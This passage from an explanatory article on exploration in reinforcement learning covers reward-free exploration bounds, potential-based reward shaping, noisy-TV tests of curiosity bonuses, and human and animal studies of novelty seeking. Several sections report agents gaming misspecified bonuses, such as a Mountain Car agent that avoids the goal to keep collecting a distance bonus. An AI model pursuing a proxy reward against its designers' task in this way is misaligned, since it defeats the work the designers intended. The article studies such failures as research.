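For example, if even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes and δ is one in 100,000, that state is insignificant and the explorer may ignore it.

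Ignoring such states is safe because they hardly affect the total reward. The algorithm sets δ to ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of a state and a step, any policy reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ, and being there can change the total reward by at most H. Together they account for less than SH × δ × H = ε/2 of the expected total reward. For every significant state and action, the explorer's mixture of policies gets there at least 1/(2SAH) as often as the policy that gets there most often. With 100 states, four actions and 10 steps, that is at least 1/8,000 as often, which is enough for the proof.

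### The price of not knowing the goal

The number of episodes the explorer needs is at most of the order

H⁵S²A / ε²

ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee with fewer than the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the agent knows its reward function from the start, SAH²/ε² is enough. The agent without a goal therefore pays an extra factor of S, the number of states. In a world with 100 states, it needs about 100 times as much experience, constants and logarithms aside.

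The table gives the formulas' values for 100 states, four actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1. The formulas leave out constants, so only the ratios between these values are meaningful.

| What the agent must be ready for | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH²/ε² | 4 million |
| Any reward, least possible | S²AH²/ε² | 400 million |
| Any reward, 2020 algorithm | H⁵S²A/ε² | 400 billion |

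The extra factor can be seen in a single state where each action leads at random to one of many end states, all about equally likely. An agent that knows the reward of each end state needs to learn only the average reward of each action, but one that must be ready for any reward has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each end state, because the eventual reward could favour any group of them. The number of trials this takes grows with the number of end states. The proof by Jin and colleagues then places many such states at the tips of a branching tree, so the agent has to learn these probabilities at every tip.

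The 2020 results left a gap between the number of episodes the algorithm used and the number any algorithm must use, which researchers have since closed. An algorithm from 2021 needs only about H³S²A/ε² episodes, and Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that this is the least possible, up to logarithms, when the effects of actions can differ from one time step to the next. They adapted the earlier tree so that the agent can wait at the start and the probabilities change at each step, which gives the agent about H times as many probabilities to learn. Learning with a known reward takes about H³SA/ε² episodes in such worlds, so exploring without one still takes about S times as many.

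How much an agent must explore depends on how many reward functions it may have to handle. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows in advance a list of M reward functions and must end up with a good policy for each. Their algorithm needs about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes. For 1,000 reward functions, log M is about 7, whereas preparing for every possible reward function in a 100-state environment replaces that factor with 100. The list would have to grow exponentially with the number of states before it required as much exploration as preparing for every possible reward function. Ridel and Cohen get a similar reduction for an agent that explores without reward but will later receive a reward function from a small, fixed set.

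The extra exploration can be worthwhile for a designer who wants an agent to learn many tasks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learning k tasks one after another takes k times as much exploration as learning one, while the amount of reward-free exploration needed does not depend on k. If both amounts depended on H in the same way, exploring first would take less in total after about S tasks, or 100 tasks in the example.

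In other settings, not knowing the goal increases the number of episodes needed by far more than a factor of S. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied worlds with too many states to list, where d numbers describe each combination of state and action. If both the rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on those numbers, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are. If the world has no randomness and only the long-run value of each action under the best policy is linear in those numbers, an agent that knows the reward can still learn efficiently, but an agent that doesn't know it needs exponentially many episodes.

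### A missing goal does not settle the motive

The invented rewards in this literature can look a lot like curiosity. Ridel and Cohen train their explorer on a reward of 1/(c + N) for each action, where c is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has already taken that action in that state at that step. Wang and colleagues use a bonus that is large where the agent's estimates are uncertain. Each bonus is the explorer's entire reward, so both explorers are curiosity-only agents. But their designers chose these rewards, and proved theorems about them, purely because the record the explorer collects is useful for later tasks.

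That settles why the exploration is done, but it leaves open what the explorer itself is aiming for. Jin and colleagues train a policy to reach a given state at a given step, and nothing in its training refers to Monday's deliveries.

The lack of a present goal is also not good evidence that an agent values information for its own sake. The formula for the value of information covers future goals if one averages over the tasks that might come up. In the coin game, a look was worth 4 when the guess mattered and 0 when the organiser paid regardless. Suppose the organiser offers the look now and will announce afterwards which game it is, with one chance in four that the guess will matter. The look is then worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. A player who pays 0.50 for it may be acting only to increase expected winnings, even with no decision to make yet. An experimenter who wants the information to be useless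 has to rule out later uses as well as present ones.

The theorems about reward-free exploration concern facts that could change which policy is best. They don't show that all curiosity is instrumental, even though almost any fact might help with some conceivable task. If no action affected anything, every policy would receive the same reward under any given reward function, and the agent would not need to explore. The reward-free explorer also stops when more data could not improve its later performance by more than about ε, and it neglects states that are too hard to reach to matter. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would have no particular reason to stop there. In principle, someone could test for this difference in behaviour, but they would have to know which future tasks the agent was preparing for.

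### Learning as a decision problem

A more familiar kind of learner has one task but doesn't yet know how the world works, so it too has to decide when information is worth collecting. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) analyses this choice with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent starts with probabilities for the different worlds it might be in. The state also includes the agent's whole history of observations, so an action can change both where the agent is and what it knows. A learning algorithm is then a policy for this larger problem, and the best policy explores the right amount for those starting probabilities.

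Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and moving between the plants costs 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. The alternative is to visit the bush, taste it, and return to the weed if there is no food. At the moment of tasting, that plan is worth

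0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (−5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

Counting the journey, looking is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600 from the start. The caterpillar should go and look, even though it will find nothing nine times out of ten. A less patient caterpillar, with γ = 0.8, should stay, because the same calculation gives 105 for staying and about 100 for looking.

Many common learning algorithms would get the patient caterpillar's choice wrong. According to Lidayan and colleagues, these algorithms act as if their current beliefs were fixed, so they compare only plans that ignore what they might learn. Staying on the weed is worth 420, while going to the bush and staying there is worth 280 on average, so the caterpillar never leaves the weed. The algorithms leave out the plan of tasting the bush and then deciding whether to stay. A curiosity bonus can compensate by adding a reward for going to look.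 On this account, designers need such bonuses largely because their algorithms don't calculate the value of information.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing since the start. The value of information is how much its observations have changed that expectation. A caterpillar standing at the bush without having tasted it can expect 637. If it then finds the bush empty, it can expect only 394, so its value of information is −243. The V of the coin game is different because it is averaged over all possible results before looking, so a bad result can't make it negative.

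The distinction between the value of information and the value of opportunity helps to sort the bonuses that designers use. Rewards for prediction error, rarely visited states and information gain are all rough signals of the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a known goal signals the value of opportunity. Either kind of reward can mislead an agent when it doesn't match the value it is meant to signal. The best-known example is a reward for a surprising observation from which the agent learns nothing useful.

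### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

Even a well-chosen bonus poses a problem once the agent has learned what it needs. If the bonus keeps paying, the agent may go on collecting it at the expense of the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

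for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, state X has potential 0 and state Y has potential 10. Moving from X to Y pays 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back pays 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second payment comes a step later, so it counts for −9, and the round trip earns exactly nothing. A flat bonus of 9 for every arrival at Y would instead reward the agent for going back and forth forever.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the payments add up to −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, plus a final term that vanishes in an endless task with bounded potentials. Every policy gets the same total from the bonus, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. (In tasks that end, the designer has to make sure that the final potential doesn't depend on what the agent did, usually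 by setting it to zero.)

Lidayan and colleagues extend the idea by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history, and therefore on what it has learned. In one of their examples, only one of 100 levers gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried 20 levers gets a bonus of 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1 for trying a new one and 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 for repeating an old one. The new lever's bonus is higher by 0.9, but the higher count lowers every later bonus by 0.1, and the discounted sum of those reductions is also 0.9. The bonus therefore wouldn't change the choices of an agent that took full account of the future. It works on real learners because their early estimates are poor, and it encourages them to explore when they would otherwise explore too little. Once the agent has tried all 100 levers, every pull gets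 the same −10, so the bonus no longer favours any of them.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus is guaranteed not to change which learning algorithm is best in any problem if and only if it has this potential-based form. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee about a problem that includes the learner's knowledge does not carry over to the original task, so an ordinary agent that is learning a policy needs a separate result. For that case, Lidayan and colleagues also require that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The potential must then eventually stop rising noticeably, after which the bonus can give a bad policy only a negligible advantage. The prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues does not meet these conditions as it stands, because prediction error can rise as well as fall.

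### Levers, gamblers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues compared the potential-based lever bonus with one that never runs out, which rewarded the agent for the variety of its last ten pulls. Both agents could earn 10 per pull from the one good lever. The agent with the potential-based bonus tried more levers than an agent with no bonus and then settled on the good one. The agent with the variety bonus kept switching between the good lever and the others, which earned it more in total, counting the bonus, but less of the real reward.

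The second agent resembles a player in the coin game who keeps paying for useless looks. It gives up 10 each time it pulls a dud, long after it has nothing left to learn from them. This is still not evidence that it seeks knowledge, since it is rewarded for varied pulls whether or not it learns from them.

The bandit experiment used a gambling machine with two arms. One arm, chosen at random, paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and a player had ten pulls. An outer learning algorithm trained a small neural network to play well across many such machines, which meant learning how to explore. Without a bonus, the networks at first explored too much, trying both arms more than they should, and they improved slowly. The researchers therefore chose a potential that encouraged staying with an arm that had paid out: the number of pulls so far on whichever arm paid out first.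 Networks trained with it improved faster and still reached the best strategy.

When the researchers gave the same count directly as a reward, the networks stuck too readily with one arm. If the 10 per cent arm happened to produce a reward first, they kept pulling it regardless of later results, at an expected loss of 0.8 per pull. They never reached the best strategy. The right correction can therefore be a push towards information or away from it, depending on which way the learner errs.

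Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car must get out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three bonuses based on how far the car gets from the valley floor.

| Bonus | Effect on exploration | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance, paid at every step | Car gets further early on | Avoids the flag to go on collecting the bonus |
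| Current distance as a potential | Little help | Best policy unchanged |
| Greatest distance so far as a potential | Car gets further sooner | Reaches the flag sooner than without a bonus |

The plain bonus backfires because the researchers multiplied the distance by 4, so any step spent more than 0.25 from the valley floor brought a bonus larger than the step penalty of 1, and reaching the flag would have ended the bonuses. They note that whether this bonus does harm depends on its size, so a small enough permanent bonus need not change the final behaviour. The potential-based versions are safe at any size. Using the current distance as a potential probably failed to help because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back, which it has to do to build up speed. Rolling back does not reduce the greatest distance so far, which records what the agent has discovered it can do.

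### When the guarantee gets in the way

These are small problems, and a guarantee about the best policy does not help if the agent never finds that policy. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several safe bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents seldom score without a curiosity bonus. None of the earlier safe methods beat an agent trained with an ordinary bonus for unfamiliar screens, which carries no guarantee.

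One of those methods comes from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which shows how to convert any intrinsic reward so that adding it doesn't change which policies are best. The agent collects its bonus as usual, and the last step of the episode subtracts it all. Because of discounting, the deduction has to be much larger than the original bonus. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the start requires subtracting about 23,000 at the end. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are long, these deductions overwhelmed the learning, and the agent never scored a point. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, so a bonus meant to reflect the value of information should not be cancelled when the episode ends.

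Another method fades the bonus out, so that only the game score remains for the second half of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues see a trade-off between keeping the original task intact and making good use of curiosity. The fall also suggests that the game score alone was not enough to maintain the agent's skills, even though those skills had been earning points.

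Forbes and colleagues then designed a bonus that changes only when it would mislead the agent. Using the agent's estimates of future score and future bonus, the method lowers the bonus just enough to keep it from making a worse action look better than it should, and raises it when it would discourage a good action. The best version phased in these corrections during training, as the estimates became more reliable. Over 20 runs it scored higher than the ordinary curiosity bonus (p = 0.038), and the agent could keep receiving intrinsic reward until the end. The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on a stable policy, so the guarantee is only approximate in a game of this size.

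## Random screens as a test of what a curiosity bonus rewards

In most environments, an agent meets surprises, unfamiliar sights and new knowledge in the same places, so its behaviour does not show which one its bonus rewards. Pure randomness separates them because it keeps producing surprises after there is nothing left to learn. An agent that seeks knowledge should eventually lose interest in a noisy TV, while one that seeks surprise should keep watching. Researchers have used this difference to compare curiosity bonuses and, more recently, to study people.

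### A fair random digit

Suppose a screen shows a random digit from 0 to 9 at every step, with each digit equally likely. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the agent gave it in advance. An agent that knows how the screen works gives each digit probability 0.1, so each one brings log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of surprise, however many it has already seen. The agent's information gain is zero, because no digit changes its beliefs about the screen. A squared-error bonus doesn't shrink either, because even the best forecast, the mean of 4.5, has an average squared error of 8.25.

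Before it knows the rule, the agent does have something to learn. Suppose it thinks the screen is equally likely to be random or stuck on 7. The first digit then brings 2.42 bits of surprise on average. Of this, 0.76 bits is information about which kind of screen it is. The other 1.66 bits comes from randomness that the agent could not have predicted even if it had known. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that the same split holds in general for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly:

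expected surprise = expected information gain + unavoidable randomness

If the first digit is a 3, the agent knows that the screen is random. From then on, its information gain is zero, but its expected surprise rises from 2.42 to 3.32 bits. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore has more reason to watch the screen after learning that it is random than before.

Events that aren't truly random can also have this effect. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to predict ordinary events because its learning algorithm is weak, its predictor is too simple or it sees only part of the environment.

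### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see agents fall into this trap in their video games, so they built an environment to produce it. They put a television in the nine-room maze that agents with a curiosity bonus had learned to cross, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

The television drastically slowed learning, whether the agent used random features or inverse-dynamics features, but after long enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently. These agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, which may be what eventually drew them away from the screen. The experiment therefore shows that a random screen can compete with a task, but not how much time a curiosity-only agent would spend in front of one.

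Pathak and colleagues designed inverse-dynamics features to ignore irrelevant noise, but the features didn't help here, probably because this television changes only when the agent presses the button. A new picture is good evidence of which action the agent took, so training encourages the encoder to represent it.

### Four things a bonus can reward

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (*Novelty or Surprise?*, 2013) observe that researchers often use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, although the two are very different. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (*Novelty is not surprise*, 2021) illustrate the difference with a kitchen that is missing its fridge. The sight is novel, but it is surprising only if you didn't know that your room-mate had sent the fridge away for repair.

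Surprise depends on what the agent expected to follow from its last state and action. Novelty depends only on how rarely the agent has met a state, whatever led to it. Xu and colleagues define the novelty of a state as

N = −log [(C + 1) / (t + n)]

where C is the number of times the agent has visited the state, t is the number of steps so far, and n is the number of states. Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. Learning progress measures how much the agent's predictor improves, for example by subtracting its error on an observation after training from its error before.

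| Reward | What it measures | What happens at a random screen |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | How unexpected the observation is | Never fades |
| Novelty | How rarely the agent has met it | Fades if the screen has few pictures, lasts if the supply is large |
| Information gain | How far it changes the agent's beliefs about the environment | Falls to zero once the agent knows the rule |
| Learning progress | How much the predictor improves | Averages about zero once the predictor stops improving |

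Information gain has the strongest guarantee. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under mild conditions it shrinks to zero as the agent learns how the environment works, even if the environment is noisy. It is hard to compute exactly because the calculation requires a probability for every way the environment might work. An approximation that takes less computation is to train several predictors and reward the agent for going where they disagree. At a random screen, well-trained predictors all give the same flat forecast, so they disagree little. In an unexplored room, they disagree more because they have not yet been trained on data from it.

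Learning progress is easier to compute but harder to define. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes it as an abstract target, for which prediction error and its change over time are only proxies. The choice of proxy can determine whether a bonus works at all, as an experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* shows. Bhaskara and Wang built a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent moves freely between the halves for 35,000 steps while a predictor learns which pattern belongs to which cell. They then measured the predictor's error on the left half, the only part with anything to learn.

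| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

A predictor that forecast mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half, because it spent nearly all its time among the random cells. One-step learning progress did better, but still worse than moving at random. It relies on a single before-and-after comparison, which is noisy. Bhaskara and Wang's own reward uses a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each cell after training, and subtracts that from the current error. If the estimate for a random cell is too low, the agent keeps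 returning, and the extra visits correct the estimate. Random movement is a strong competitor in a small open grid, so the gaps between methods might be different in a maze with walls.

Elmoznino and colleagues found the same pattern in tests with no space to move through. In one, agents played Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs using feedback on earlier guesses. In the ordinary game, agents trained on surprise did about as well as agents trained on finding the code. The researchers then made one colour in each game unreliable by replacing any peg of that colour with a random one before working out the feedback. Agents trained on surprise now did worse than random guessing, while agents trained on two forms of learning progress still did well.

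In another test, agents chose where to measure an unknown function, and measurements were much noisier in some regions than in others. As training went on, the surprise agents earned more and more reward from their curiosity bonus, but their measurements became less and less useful for estimating the function.

The potential-based bonuses of Lidayan and colleagues stop a random screen from changing which behaviour is best in the long run, but a learner can still waste a lot of time on it if the underlying signal is surprise. Not all newer signals have this weakness. Mohamed and colleagues' C-TeC agent still visited every state in a large grid that had a region of random colours.

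### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a learning-progress reward that scales to images. They took the idea from findings in neuroscience that people keep track of how fast they are learning and use this to decide what to explore. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), has two networks. The predictor forecasts the next observation. The error model estimates how large an error the previous version of the predictor would have made in the same situation. The agent's reward is

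r = (expected log error of the previous predictor) − (log error of the current predictor)

The agent is rewarded for reducing its prediction error, not for the error itself. Suppose it goes through a door, where the previous predictor would have had an error of about 0.20 and the current one has an error of 0.10. The reward is ln(0.20/0.10), or about 0.69. At a random screen, the error might be 0.20 both before and after the update, so the reward would be zero.

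A simpler design would keep a copy of the old predictor and compare it directly with the new one. Hou and colleagues prove that this comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something. The error model avoids this by averaging over possible earlier predictors. Under the paper's assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The reward can still be large when the agent has learned only a little, because the proof gives only a lower bound. The proof also assumes that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, which is not true of a maze with a television in one corner. Given these limits, the main support for LPM comes from its tests.

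The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture again, and a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. With LPM, the reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two transitions differently, so an agent would have favoured the random one for a time. ETD, which bases its reward on distance in time from earlier states, kept giving the random transition a higher reward.

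The second test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. Over ten runs of each version, LPM agents visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method both times. ETD did slightly better in the ordinary maze, visiting 1,276 places to LPM's 1,269 or so. Averaged over all three versions, LPM visited 7.6 per cent more places than the next best method.

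Hou and colleagues also used a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that freezes the car and produces random readings. Without this control, LPM agents covered 76.5 per cent of the possible positions and speeds, less than several rivals. With it, they covered 67.0 per cent. Agents rewarded for disagreement among several predictors fell from 91.2 to 61.0 per cent. Those with inverse-dynamics features had the largest drop, from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent, which fits the explanation of why such features failed to help in Burda and colleagues' maze. LPM's lead over the disagreement reward under noise is uncertain, given only five runs per method and a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Its smaller loss of coverage is more convincing, but came with less exploration when there was no noise.

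In Atari games, the researchers combined each bonus with the game score and added idle actions that showed a random photograph. LPM did best in four of six games. Adding the photographs lowered its score in *Space Invaders* by 3.9 per cent, whereas the score of the method that had done best without them dropped to zero. LPM agents also began to score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, whereas agents with an older bonus for unfamiliar screens needed 50 million.

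These results show that engineers can design a curiosity bonus that gives little reward for randomness. As with any training signal, though, the trained agent may pursue something other than what the bonus rewards.

### An alarm and a random display

A trained agent can also fail because its learning algorithm never finds the behaviour that would earn the most reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) avoid this problem by calculating the highest-earning behaviour under each reward. They then ask whether that behaviour collects the best evidence available.

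Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes an irreversible choice to inspect or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then goes dark. If it plays, it learns nothing about the alarm yet, but the display stays on. The agent can then press a button to set a digit on the display, and the machine adds one of two colours at random. The agent knows exactly how the display works, so playing with it teaches nothing. Steps with the display alternate with steps on which the agent can hear whether the alarm is ringing, whichever choice it made.

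Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether someone who has one policy's record could use it to produce a convincing record of the other. An agent that inspected can produce a convincing record of playing by copying what it heard from the alarm and flipping a coin for each colour on the display. An agent that played can't reconstruct the result of the inspection, because silence up to any given moment fits both an alarm that never rings and one that will ring later. However long it waits, its answer will be no better than a coin toss for some possible alarm. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration than playing.

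An agent rewarded for surprise should nevertheless play. Viteri and colleagues have the agent start with a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, one quarter that it rings at the first opportunity, one eighth at the second, and so on. The first observation brings 2 bits of surprise on average with either choice. Listening to the alarm brings another 2 bits in total if the agent played, but only 1 bit if it inspected, because an agent that inspected already knows part of the answer. The display makes playing the better choice for every discount factor between 0 and 1, because it brings 1 bit at every display step to an agent that played and nothing to one that inspected.

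Two other rewards lead to the same choice for different reasons. Empowerment rewards an agent for being in situations where its actions strongly influence what it will observe. The agent has 1 bit of control over the digit on the working display and none on a dark display. The count bonus is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already made N times. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but blanks. A blank it has seen 62 times gives a bonus of 0.13, while a combination of digit and colour it has seen 16 times gives 0.24. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

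| Reward | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Surprise, discounted | Play |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Play |
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Play |
| Information gain, discounted or over a fixed number of steps | Inspect |
| Information gain, undiscounted total | Either |

In the last row, an agent that inspects gains 1 bit at once and another by listening, while an agent that plays gains its 2 bits only by listening. Inspecting gets information sooner, which matters if the agent discounts the future or has limited time. Otherwise, the totals are equal and information gain gives the agent no reason to inspect.

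Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie cannot happen if the numbers of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite and the agent initially gives each world a probability above zero. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another also earns strictly more undiscounted information gain. The theorem does not cover the alarm example because the alarm's delay has no upper limit. The result extends to some infinite collections of worlds under further technical conditions.

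After ten silent listening steps, an agent that played instead of inspecting would put the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, so for most purposes it would know nearly as much as one that inspected. It is judged to have explored worse because the comparison uses the least favourable world, in which the alarm rings later than anyone has waited. If the alarm could ring only within the first hundred listening steps, a patient player would eventually learn everything an inspector knew. The finding about incentives still holds despite this objection. The surprise reward would favour playing even if the inspection revealed something far more important, as long as the agent valued the future enough for the display's endless bits to outweigh the inspection.

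A reward based on changes in belief can still favour learning less over learning more. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with four unknown bits, each 0 or 1, which makes 16 possibilities. The agent can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total change in the probabilities it gives to the 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities and doubles the probabilities of the rest, a total change of 1. Three such steps add up to 3, so the agent gets more reward for learning three bits one at a time than for learning all four at once. Information gain doesn't have this flaw, because it is 4 bits for learning all four and 3 bits for learning three.

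### The same test on people

If people follow their learning progress, as the research behind LPM suggests, they should grow bored with a source of randomness once they understand it. An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues could not test this because nothing in it was random. Twelve people clicked through a network of pictures to find a goal, and a model that sought novelty matched their exploration best. But the pictures people had seen least were nearest the goal, so seeking novelty was a good way to find it.

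In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added a large random part to such a network. The network had 61 states, each shown as a picture with three discs to click. Six pictures formed a path to the goal, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. One disc on the fourth picture of the path led to one of 50 further pictures, chosen at random. On each of those, one disc always led back to the path and the other two led to another random picture. The first disc a participant clicked on the fourth picture became the one that led to the random part, so everyone entered it at least once.

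The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they would receive the sum of the prizes they found. They did not know that the path almost always led to the same goal. The researchers assigned that goal's value at random, so after the first round some people had found the best prize and others had reason to hope for a better one. The analysis covers 57 of the 63 participants, with 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

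The random part separates the possible motives because it contains so many pictures. Suppose someone has taken 200 steps, half of them there. On average, they have seen each random picture about twice and each of the eight ordinary pictures about twelve times. Xu and colleagues' formula then gives a random picture a novelty of 6.4 bits and an ordinary one 4.3. A novelty-seeker therefore keeps going back to the random part. A surprise-seeker does too, because the next picture there is always unpredictable. Someone seeking information gain should lose interest after working out that the pictures come up at random.

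People with a lower prize searched longer in the later rounds and spent a larger share of their time in the random part. In the 2-franc group, the search did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth, although by then they had had plenty of opportunity to learn that the random part led nowhere. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept visiting it, even though they knew there was no better prize.

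Confusion about the layout does not easily explain these visits. When the participants later drew the connections between some of the pictures, 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. Just over a quarter also linked the fourth picture to the one random picture on the sheet. Half of those had never made that move, so they apparently understood how the random part worked in general.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to the participants' clicks. The models differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain, surprise or nothing. The novelty model fitted best by a wide margin, both overall and within each prize group, with information gain second. It predicted over 40 per cent of individual choices in the first round and over 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The researchers caution that their model, which has about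 30 adjustable parameters, is better seen as a summary of behaviour than as a description of people's thought processes.

They also think the result may not carry over to exploration without a prize. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) studied people who freely explored sequences with varying amounts of noise. Their account gives a role to both expected learning progress and novelty. People may well follow different signals when they explore freely than when they search for something specific.

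### Novelty as an end or as a way to find prizes

The value of the prize people had already found had a large effect on their search. It should have had little effect if they sought novelty only for its own sake. The 2-franc group had a sound financial reason to keep looking, and they may have used novelty as a rule of thumb for where to look. The rule worked badly here because the random part offered endless unfamiliar pictures and no prizes, but following it could still have been a means of looking for prizes.

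If novelty were only a means to a better prize, the 4-franc group should have stopped visiting the random part. Some kept visiting it, which is the experiment's best evidence that unfamiliar pictures held some appeal of their own, but the evidence is weak. Payment depended only on which goals people reached, so a detour took time and clicks but did not reduce their pay. As with the free look in the coin game, even an indifferent player might take it. Some participants may have forgotten the way, continued a habit from the first round or clicked carelessly. The 4-franc group did score lowest in the drawing test, at about 0.44 against 0.56 for the 2-franc group, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect drawing is 1. They had also spent less time exploring, which could explain the difference.

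Modirshanechi and colleagues assumed that four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions weren't paying attention, and excluded them. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If those three were absorbed in the random pictures, the published figures understate how attractive novelty was to people who had nothing left to win.

Even firm evidence that people seek novelty for its own sake would not show that they value information for its own sake. The random pictures were new to look at, but after a while they taught nothing further about how the network worked, and a person who wanted only that knowledge would have left. The researchers made clicks free to keep the task close to the noisy-TV problem. Charging a few centimes for each random picture would have given the 4-franc group a reason to stay on the path, and if anyone had kept paying, habit or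 indifference would have been a much weaker explanation.

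## Animals that choose news they cannot use

Experiments on observing behaviour offer subjects news of an outcome they cannot change, whereas people in the picture network could always hope that a detour would lead to a better prize. Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, trace the method to L. B. Wyckoff's 1951 thesis. Wyckoff's pigeons pecked at a white key that produced food every 30 seconds in some periods and none in others. If a pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in a good period and green in a bad one. The pigeons readily learned to press the pedal, although it never changed the food.

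The colours still had some use, since a pigeon that saw green could save itself some pecking. Later designs removed this use too, by making the reward independent of what the animal does after its choice.

### Two monkeys and a drink of water

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka let two macaque monkeys choose whether to find out in advance how much water they would get. Two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. A shape then appeared for 2.25 seconds, followed by a drink of water that was equally likely to be large (about 1 millilitre) or tiny (0.04 millilitres). After one colour, a cross always meant a large drink and a wave pattern a tiny one. After the other colour, the shape was random. The choice of colour had no effect on the size of the drink.

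After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always. This choice didn't reduce the amount of water they received, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have given up any water for the information.

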